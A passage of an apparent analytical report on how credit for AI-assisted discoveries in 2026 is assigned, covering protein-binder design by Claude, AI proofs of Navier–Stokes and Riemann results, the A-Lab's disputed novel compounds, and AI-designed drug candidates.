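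AlphaFold-Multimer supplied much more of the hypothesis than PSI-BLAST, which also proposed TMEM81. PSI-BLAST only showed that TMEM81 was related to SPACA6, while AlphaFold-Multimer predicted which proteins TMEM81 binds and where they touch, in enough detail for the scientists to alter individual amino acids and see what happened. This difference weakens the best reply to the objection, which is that nobody wants to credit PSI-BLAST, and that much of the software in biology would have a claim to credit if pointing to a candidate were enough.

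The instrument view is therefore right about who should get the credit but understates what the system contributed. Caparelli Piochi classes AlphaFold as a tool, but in this study it was closer to what he calls an assistant, because the scientists chose among the candidates it offered. For a safety official, the label matters less than the range of ideas the system can produce. Although AlphaFold-Multimer produced an idea that specialists had missed, it can produce only one kind of idea.

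### Agents that choose what to predict

The comparison with a microscope depends on a scientist deciding where to point it. Since 2025, AI agents have taken over some of those decisions.

In the Virtual Lab, an early system of AI agents, a lead agent directed specialist agents in designing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* explains that a human proposed the question and the agents designed the computational method. A commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, puts the human share at about 1% of the content generated. That figure is a poor guide to attribution because it measures text, so it barely counts the question and leaves out laboratory work.

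Agents released in 2026 make more of the detailed choices. *Latent-Y* (2026) describes one that starts from a text prompt, reads the literature, and chooses which part of a target protein an antibody should bind to. The agent in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) has the narrower job of adjusting the related sequences given to a structure predictor. It improved average accuracy on three benchmarks, but the benchmarks determined which proteins it worked on.

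The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), which describes how two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 16 targets. The report lists "Claude Science", the company's research software, as first author, ahead of the only human author. Claude chose which part of each target to model and which patch to aim for, decided which candidates to run through structure predictors, and picked the final 30 designs for each target. During the campaigns, people sent only short instructions to resume after a technical failure.

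Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10–15% as typical for such projects. For RBX1, a protein used in an earlier open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with nine of 245 competition designs.

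People still contributed a great deal. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, confirms that Anthropic's team chose the targets. Staff also wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words, which included the scoring method for ranking designs, and revised its operational instructions over several test campaigns. They supplied reading material that included reports on earlier competitions. Specialist models built by others generated the structures. Two of these models, both versions of RFdiffusion from Baker's group, produced 385 of the 1,315 designs whose origins the report counts. If these models are instruments, Claude took the place of a scientist in using them.

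The record is unusually useful as evidence of capability because it includes the failures. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Nobody determined any design's structure experimentally, so the tests show that the designs bind but not that they bind the way Claude's models predicted.

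In all these cases, people had decided the broad question, and usually the target proteins, before the agent started. The closest to an exception is Manifold Bio, which used Claude Science to nominate the targets for its latest experiments, according to Anthropic. The agent therefore made choices much earlier in the project, although the company had already decided what kind of medicine it wanted to make.

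The habit of crediting humans in this field developed around programs that answer one question at a time, not agents that can run a design project for two days, so it is no evidence that AI systems can't do research on their own. The Claude campaigns are good evidence that an agent can run such a project, but much weaker evidence that it can keep a line of research going, because each campaign ended when Claude delivered its designs, and Claude never had to revise its ideas in light of the laboratory results. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", and points out that biological tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. A more direct test would be to ask an agent which proteins are still missing from our account of fertilisation, let it choose its own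 starting proteins and experiments, and see what it does if the first few knockout mice are fertile.

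## Mathematics: how the major AI proofs of 2026 were credited

A computer can check a proof without the laboratory tests that a predicted protein complex needs, so few people doubted the major mathematical results of 2026 for long. Most of the arguments were about credit. A judge can compare the cases more easily by asking of each who chose the problem, what the humans and the system each supplied, who signed the result, and who objected.

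### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős studied how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. A straight row gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 he found a way of scaling the grid that gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for the best arrangements. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

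Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries put more pairs of points at the right distance. Number theorists knew these systems well but did not expect them to matter for plane geometry.

*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff were testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not singled this one out. By that account, people chose the collection but supplied no mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a "straightforward query to a chatbot". OpenAI also released an abridged version of the model's reasoning and measured how often its models solved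 the problem with different amounts of computing. Few developers take such measurements, which help to show whether the original success was a fluke.

The announcement lists its author as OpenAI, as the paper on the company's ten August results later did. Here too, a personal name would have misled readers about who had the idea, but without one, no particular person is responsible for the citations. Outside mathematicians largely took on that responsibility by signing a companion paper that explains the argument and traces its sources. Crediting the model with the proof and having named people vouch for the account of it worked better than the hurried release in August.

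The methods came from prior work. According to an article from the Mathematical Association of America, the model added a willingness to suppose that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches until one worked. The article adds that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity".

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's proof establishes versions C and D of the official Navier–Stokes problem, in which a flow breaks down and a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. The other two versions, A and B, require a proof that a smooth flow always stays smooth.

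OpenAI dates the start of the work to September 1, when its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour was wrong, but OpenAI later realised that it came from work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. They had used AI to find a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force applied. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28, and the rumour prompted its researchers to try the model on every open Millennium problem.

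Staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations as an easier exercise and, after about 50 hours, found a breakdown that needs no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one was ready. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them. A group of around 10,000 agents that had received this help finished the proof about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

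The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes, and 300 billion on all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would put Navier–Stokes at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives said only that it cost "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026). By either figure, the proof cost more than the $1 million prize. Hardly any other user could have paid for it, and no user outside OpenAI had access to the model.

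Three news outlets covering the same announcement credited different parties. Quanta Magazine credited the users, mathematicians at OpenAI who had the agents "under their direction". Scientific American credited the developer, writing that the solver was "an artificial intelligence start-up". Smithsonian magazine credited the system, writing that the solution didn't come from a mathematician.

### Buckmaster's allegations

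Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. He said the company first told him its model had simply received the problem statement, and he learned only later in the conversation how many people had worked on the effort. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. He said he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He added that he did not know whether the company had used their data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

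OpenAI denied his account of how the work began, The Next Web reported. But in its own announcement, OpenAI traced the start of the effort to a rumour about the two men, which agrees with part of his account. The dispute is over whether OpenAI learned anything more, such as the method. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that the two men's de-identified usage data contributed, but considers this unlikely.

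OpenAI also offered to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement and to show them its prompts. It argues that the proofs differ significantly, and that even the Euler results differ because only the pair's version uses an outside force. These points are reasonable, but the announcement congratulates Alpöge and Buckmaster without mentioning Diego Córdoba or Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who also have a claim to credit.

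Others were quicker to credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the two mathematicians in Madrid. Tao (2026) described Alpöge and Buckmaster's work as an extension of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. That approach stacks fluid motions so that the slower ones amplify each small, rapidly varying correction exponentially until it dominates, just in time for the next correction. Tao repeated the credit in a longer post, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Buckmaster also credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea.

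Torres reports that in October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof released with it. The Lean proof settles the problem, but it doesn't verify the written proof, and someone still has to answer for that. On November 20, less than three months after OpenAI's result, the mathematicians Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes their heavy use of AI and says the paper still needs proper professional writing. Their result is stronger than OpenAI's, but OpenAI keeps its priority on the version with a force.

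### Why the source of an idea is so hard to prove

An unpublished draft could have influenced OpenAI's proof in several ways, each leaving different evidence. If agents read the draft while they worked, their logs should show it, but only OpenAI has the full logs, which contain 2.7 million messages for Navier–Stokes alone. If a person heard about the method and mentioned it to a colleague, there may be no record.

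Training is the hardest route to check. It adjusts a huge number of the model's internal values a little at a time instead of storing each text separately, so nobody can reliably trace an idea back to one source. De-identification makes this harder still, because the names and other identifying details it removes to protect users are also what the company would need to find a particular user's text again.

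Comparing the two proofs can't settle the matter either. They could be similar without copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and any model trained on the literature could have started from it. They could also differ despite influence, because a model might learn from a draft that a strategy works and then carry it out in another way. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the drafts influenced the model, and that proofs this different are half as likely with that influence as without it. Learning that the proofs differ this much should lower her estimate to (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 5%. The difference is therefore evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it is too weak to rule out influence from the drafts.

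The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the drafts and see whether it still finds the proof. That would be extremely expensive, and one failure could be bad luck. A cheaper check would be for an independent auditor, with the mathematicians' permission, to search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. Finding none would be much better evidence than a denial. Until someone does this, the fair entry in the contribution record is "undetermined".

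Alpöge and Buckmaster affected the outcome even if OpenAI saw none of their mathematics, which makes them part of the proof's history but not its authors. OpenAI says the rumour about them prompted its effort, which probably would not have started that day otherwise. The rumour also suggested that AI could now solve problems of this difficulty, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars.

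### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis sets a limit on how irregular the primes can be. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the number of primes up to *n* is close to what one would get if each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √*n*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

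In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He began with a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas could be combined, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He counted tens of such moments and gave one as an example for other mathematicians.

His example concerns a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a version of the hypothesis that deals with polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that equals zero many times over at each of the points he wanted to count. Such a function can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with theta lifts,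 which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining √*X* of them together, or 1,000 when *X* is a million, to handle a weighted count of the primes up to *X*.

If this account is accurate, Alpöge supplied the direction and Claude supplied many of the later ideas, including at least one that astonished him. His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result from OpenAI's large October release, so a rival company's AI system is part of the prior work. The proof also needed a model that Tao describes as internal, which most people could not use.

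Alpöge had mixed incentives when he wrote the statement. Praising Claude reflects well on his employer, but it also gives away some of the credit for proving the Riemann Hypothesis. His claim about the proof's length is another reason for caution. He wrote that he released only Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the real length is about 60,000 pages. By then Marcus had already cited the larger figure to argue that the proof was inelegant. The joke doesn't discredit the rest of the statement, but the statement is the main public evidence of who did what. The working conversations with Claude would be much better evidence.

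Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI in mathematics, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The remark supports the view that few other users could have replaced him, but it doesn't show that the later ideas were his.

Reporters credited either the mathematician, Alpöge, or the AI, and sometimes the same publication did both. On November 20 Futurism ran Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Eight days later it ran Landymore's article, whose headline calls the same work an "AI proof". TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) doesn't refer to Alpöge in its headline. Readers who saw only one of these headlines would have formed quite different beliefs about what AI can do by itself, depending on which one they saw.

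No human rival has finished a proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

### Yang–Mills, spanning trees and Cohen–Lenstra

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the first part, and the second was still open in late November. Five outside experts reviewed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They accepted it but criticised OpenAI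 for not properly crediting the earlier human work it rests on. Their criticism is hard to dismiss as rivalry because they also confirmed the result.

In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the loop-free set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had wanted for decades. They signed the paper but wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Aaronson reported this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and remarked that such use of AI has become standard. Their disclosure is a model for others because it gives readers people to hold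 responsible without implying that those people had the idea.

Google DeepMind's December 2 result proves one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. "Guided" could mean that he chose the conjecture and encouraged the agents, or that he told them which lemma to prove. Anyone deciding whether the AI made the discovery would need to see the prompts to know which he did.

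### The Leiden Declaration and the Clay prizes

Mathematicians had proposed rules for such cases before most of them arose. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) appeared on June 2, less than two weeks after the unit distance announcement. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Its main rules on attribution are:

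- **Disclosure.** Papers should have a section on the tools and computing that the authors used.
- **Responsibility.** Human authors alone answer for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations.
- **Authorship.** Credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems".
- **Sources.** Authors should make an active effort to find the work that made a result possible, because AI tools are bad at citing it. If they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.
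- **Publication.** Press releases and blog posts may accompany peer review but can't replace it.

The rule on sources is the most useful of these. OpenAI said in its Navier–Stokes announcement that it couldn't rule out an influence from other people's unpublished work, and it could have followed the rule by saying the same in the paper.

The authorship rule is harder to apply because it ties credit to responsibility. People have to take responsibility, since a model can't answer for errors. But if nobody may credit a system, readers need another way to learn that the main idea came from it. Khanna, Putterman and Song solved this by signing the paper themselves and describing the AI's part plainly. Their paper seems to fit the Declaration's disclosure and responsibility rules, although a strict reader might object that it credits the AI with the ideas. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden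 Declaration*, complains that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. The complaint seems fair for the authorship rule but not for citations, since proper attribution matters whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a correct proof to award its prizes. Under rules revised in 2018, a solution must appear in a respected refereed journal or another outlet that the institute's advisers accept. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. Nobody can therefore win for Navier–Stokes or Riemann before late 2028. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the Riemann proof still lacks both a full human explanation and the institute's recognition.

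The Clay rules also allow the advisers to recognise earlier work on which a solution crucially depends, or to include its author in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could benefit from this even though OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Grigori Perelman turned down the only Millennium Prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton's earlier work had contributed as much as his own.

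### Whether an unread proof is a discovery

The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody had read it when mathematicians accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a day, without needing to know why the theorem is true. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers accepted every step.

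De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, deny that a proof in this condition solves a problem. They were writing about Navier–Stokes, but their argument applies even better to Riemann:

1. Mathematicians want a proof to be logically valid, and they also want to understand from it why the theorem is true.
2. In the past the two came together, because nobody could write an enormous valid proof without grasping its main ideas.
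3. AI can now produce a valid proof whose ideas no human has grasped.
4. Such a proof gives an answer to the question but not a solution.

They compare the result to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. They also quote the Clay Institute's explanation that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

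Tao (2026) made a related point about first proofs five days before OpenAI's announcement. Knowing whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down would hardly change weather forecasts or climate models. The problem's value lay largely in the progress it would lead to, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would contaminate it as a source of further advances. Mathematicians have less reason to spend years looking for a readable proof once they know the answer. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts makes the duty to explain a condition of acceptance, warning authors, "Until you fix your exposition, your ideas will not enter the canon." *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) also criticises OpenAI for spreading hundreds of results over 719 files with poor attribution.

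One reply is that mathematicians already accept theorems that no single person understands. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) says no human had fully understood it before the company Axiom Math translated it into Lean. Yet few people would deny that mathematicians discovered the classification. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that different specialists understood different parts, so the community understood the whole. In November, nobody could say that of the Riemann proof, although Alpöge may have understood some of it. This is a difference of degree, and it will shrink as people work through the proof.

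Another reply is that certainty is valuable even without understanding. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which he expects to take years, but he doesn't conclude that the hypothesis is unproved until then.

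AI proofs also differ widely in how much mathematicians learn from them. In the companion paper on unit distances, Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understand the field better and answered with "a moderated yes", because the proof revealed that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than they had realized. Tao ranked the three results of November 20 by how well people had digested them. He put first a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can break down without an outside force, and he put the Riemann proof last. The Euler paper is some evidence against the fear he expressed in September, since people still took the trouble to write a readable proof after OpenAI had announced an answer to the same question. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds that mathematicians have generally responded positively, although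 everyone expects the daily work to change.

The strongest reason not to make understanding the test of discovery is that it would credit the wrong people. Someone who publishes a clear explanation of the Riemann proof in 2029 will have done important work, perhaps harder than many original proofs, but it would be strange to say that they discovered that the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that important work remains, and prize committees should reward the people who do it. The contribution record can list that work in a separate entry and leave the entry for the proof unchanged.

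### The cases compared

| Case | Who chose the problem | What humans supplied | What the system supplied | Who signed or released it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI, as part of a list | A query; later checking and explanation | The disproof | OpenAI; outsiders signed the companion paper | No named person answers for the proof |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, after a rumour | The earlier strategy, money and steering | The proof and its Lean version | OpenAI | Buckmaster's questions about the source; credit to earlier work |
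| Riemann | Alpöge | The direction and the starting analogy | Many of the later ideas | Alpöge | No readable proof |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI | Earlier work on which the proof rests | The proof | OpenAI | The expert committee's complaint about credit |
| Spanning trees | Presumably the three authors | Verification, simplification and clarification | The main ideas | Khanna, Putterman and Song | The Declaration's rule against crediting AI, read strictly |
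| Cohen–Lenstra | Not clear | Pagano's guidance | Most of the work, by DeepMind's account | Google DeepMind | Too recent for a settled view |

The following verdicts are for a prize committee in December 2026 and cover only the key idea.

| Case | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI's model, using known number theory | An earlier source for the link to geometry |
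| Navier–Stokes | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the strategy; OpenAI's agents for the final step | An audit of the training data and the logs |
| Riemann | Alpöge and Claude together, with Claude leading in the later stages | The working conversations |
| Yang–Mills existence | Undetermined between the system and earlier researchers | A step-by-step account of what the proof borrowed |
| Spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Prompts showing that the authors gave it a decisive hint |
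| Cohen–Lenstra | Undetermined between Pagano and the agents | The prompts |

A safety official should rank the cases differently. The unit distance and spanning-tree results are the best evidence of what a system can do with little help. The Navier–Stokes result shows what a company can get from thousands of agents and several million dollars, whatever an audit might find about the drafts. The Riemann proof is the most impressive of the six but ranks low here because of Alpöge's guidance.

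## Chemistry: autonomous laboratories and AI-designed drugs

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but chemists usually have to make a proposed compound to find out whether it can exist. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast between mathematics and their own field in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*. Confirming that a compound should be stable takes at least a quantum-mechanical calculation, and confirming that a recipe works takes laboratory work, often for weeks. Even the calculation is inconclusive, because its typical error is about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. Chemists have made many compounds that such calculations predict to be unstable.

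Attribution is harder in chemistry because even a system that comes up with every idea needs physical labor and equipment, and the people who provide them may make decisions that nobody records. Chemists may also disagree about whether an experiment produced a new compound, because the answer depends on how precisely someone has identified it.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. King considers his own robot Adam, which formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, the first machine to do research of this kind. But the A-Lab drew far more attention in November 2023, when Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days.

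The researchers drew the list from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds. They took compounds that had no recorded experimental structure and were calculated to be stable or very nearly stable. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and families of compounds that might be difficult to handle. They also removed any composition that appeared in a handbook of known substances or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. An algorithm did much of the filtering, but people set its limits and made the final selection based on which ingredients were easy to get.

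For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with known compounds, much as a chemist would, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and examined it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the reactions observed so far to plan new attempts. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the ingredients kept forming two intermediate products that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm chose a route through a different intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%.

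A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on its structure. In the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the compounds in each sample, and a second program adjusted the proposed structures to fit the measured pattern better. When the automatic fit was poor, people took over the fitting. They also refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults.

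Of the 36 successes reported in the current version of the paper, 30 came from the recipes based on the literature. In most cases, then, the system succeeded by imitating what chemists had done before, and the follow-up algorithm was essential for only six compounds.

### Whether the compounds were new

In 2024 Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues reviewed the reported products and concluded that none of them was new. Their most important objection was that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The Materials Project lists each compound in an ordered form, in which two metals, for example, occupy separate fixed positions in the crystal. In a real sample, the two metals may share the same positions at random, and the two forms can have very similar X-ray patterns.

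Szymanski and colleagues had counted a synthesis as successful if it produced either form, so the A-Lab could succeed by their rule without making anything new.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in 2026 with *Author Correction*, which explains that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and marking the other four as inconclusive because known compounds could explain the patterns about as well. They dropped one other reported success because they had mistakenly included the compound in the training data. The result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, and the corrected paper acknowledges that other chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

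The correction answers the complaint about identification for most of the compounds and largely concedes the one about novelty. Making compounds that are *new to the platform* is still a reasonable test of capability, since the A-Lab had no recipe for them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, similarly accepts the record as support for automated synthesis but limits the claims of novelty to what the correction allows. But the 41 compounds fail as a list of discoveries for the same reason as the Erdős solutions that turned out to be in old papers. The copy of the article in PubMed Central still has its original summary, in which the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds", so anyone who counts AI discoveries from summaries will get the wrong number.

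The *Nature* paper on the A-Lab has 16 authors, all human. Its statement of contributions credits Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder with conceiving the project and Nathan Szymanski with developing the decision-making algorithms. They deserve this credit for building the A-Lab whether or not any of its compounds was new.

Newer systems can account for disorder before any laboratory work begins. Pires and colleagues connected a general-purpose agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, to their group's databases and models, and asked it for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried. It first picked a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur, then dropped it because the synthesis would release so little energy that the product would probably be a disordered alloy. With web search alone, the same agent proposed materials that the literature already discusses. This comparison is a kind of removal test, and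 it suggests that the group's decade of calculations contributed a great deal to the agent's better answers, although each answer came from a single run.

### Rentosertib and the "AI-discovered" drug

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It blocks its target, an enzyme called TNIK. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a trial of the drug in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). The title describes the drug as AI-discovered, but all 27 listed authors are people.

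The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, credits AI with both choosing the target and designing the molecule. Accounts differ in how large a role they leave for people. In its press release, the company describes the drug as "developed using" its generative AI platform, which is compatible with a large contribution from chemists. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, writes that generative AI found the target and generated the molecule "entirely".

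"Entirely" is too strong for the work as a whole. Software can rank proteins and design molecules, but people had to make the molecules and test them in cells and animals before a patient could take one. A contribution record would need to include the ranked list of targets, who picked TNIK from it, how many molecules the software generated, which ones the chemists rejected, and any changes they made to the final one. If TNIK ranked first and the chemists made the software's best molecule without changing it, "AI-discovered" is a fair description of the key idea. If they picked TNIK from a long list and redesigned the molecule, the software's role was closer to assisting them.

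The 12-week trial of 71 patients can't settle this. According to MedPath's *AI discovered drug rentosertib shows promising phase IIa results*, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, but each group was small because the patients were divided among several doses and the placebo. The result would also be just as good if a chemist had designed the same molecule without AI.

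People use "AI-discovered drug" to mean that AI identified the target, designed the molecule, found a new use for an existing medicine, or sometimes only made the work faster. Insilico reports in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that its platforms have cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate to 13 months, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the key idea came from the software. "Drug" can also mislead, because these are usually candidates, not approved medicines. According to the same article, published in June 2025, no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet got through clinical testing.

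A judge should therefore replace the phrase with a sentence that says which stage the software handled, such as "software proposed the target, and chemists chose and tested the molecule". Whether anyone can patent the molecule is a separate legal question.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, a team of AI agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a new use for an existing medicine. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The agents searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away waste. They suggested drugs and experiments, analysed the results and revised their hypotheses, which led them to ripasudil, a rho kinase inhibitor already in clinical use.

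Ghareeb and Chang call the approach "semi-autonomous", but they also call Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new candidate treatment in repeated rounds of laboratory work. The first description is more accurate, because Robin could propose the validation experiments but people had to perform them. The experiments were also done on cells, so they can't show that the drug will save anyone's sight.

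The dispute over novelty is about how broadly to state the idea. Ghareeb and Chang maintain that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. The objection is that researchers had already suggested blocking rho kinase in macular degeneration, and had studied other drugs of this class in the same type of retinal cell. If both are right, Robin's proposal was a new combination of drug and disease, but only a small step for a specialist who knew the earlier work. The result would then be weaker evidence that Robin can produce original ideas, but no weaker as evidence that it can find a promising treatment.

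A literature search for a claim like this should cover the drug, its class and the proposed mechanism separately, just as it would cover each step of a proof. The paper's authors are all people, and Robin appears in the title.

### General-purpose models in the Maria laboratory

The strongest chemistry results of 2026 came from general-purpose models connected to Maria, Molecule.one's platform that combines a chemistry agent with a robotic laboratory. In each case, the model had much more control over which experiments to run than the A-Lab had.

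OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the first, from June. Chan–Lam coupling joins carbon to nitrogen, but it gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, which are useful in making medicines. Chemists prompted GPT-5.4 with the open-ended goal of improving an important type of reaction. It generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and the chemists chose four of the best to test. One proposal was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO to the Chan–Lam reaction. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and under the best conditions the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients, the yield rose for 11.

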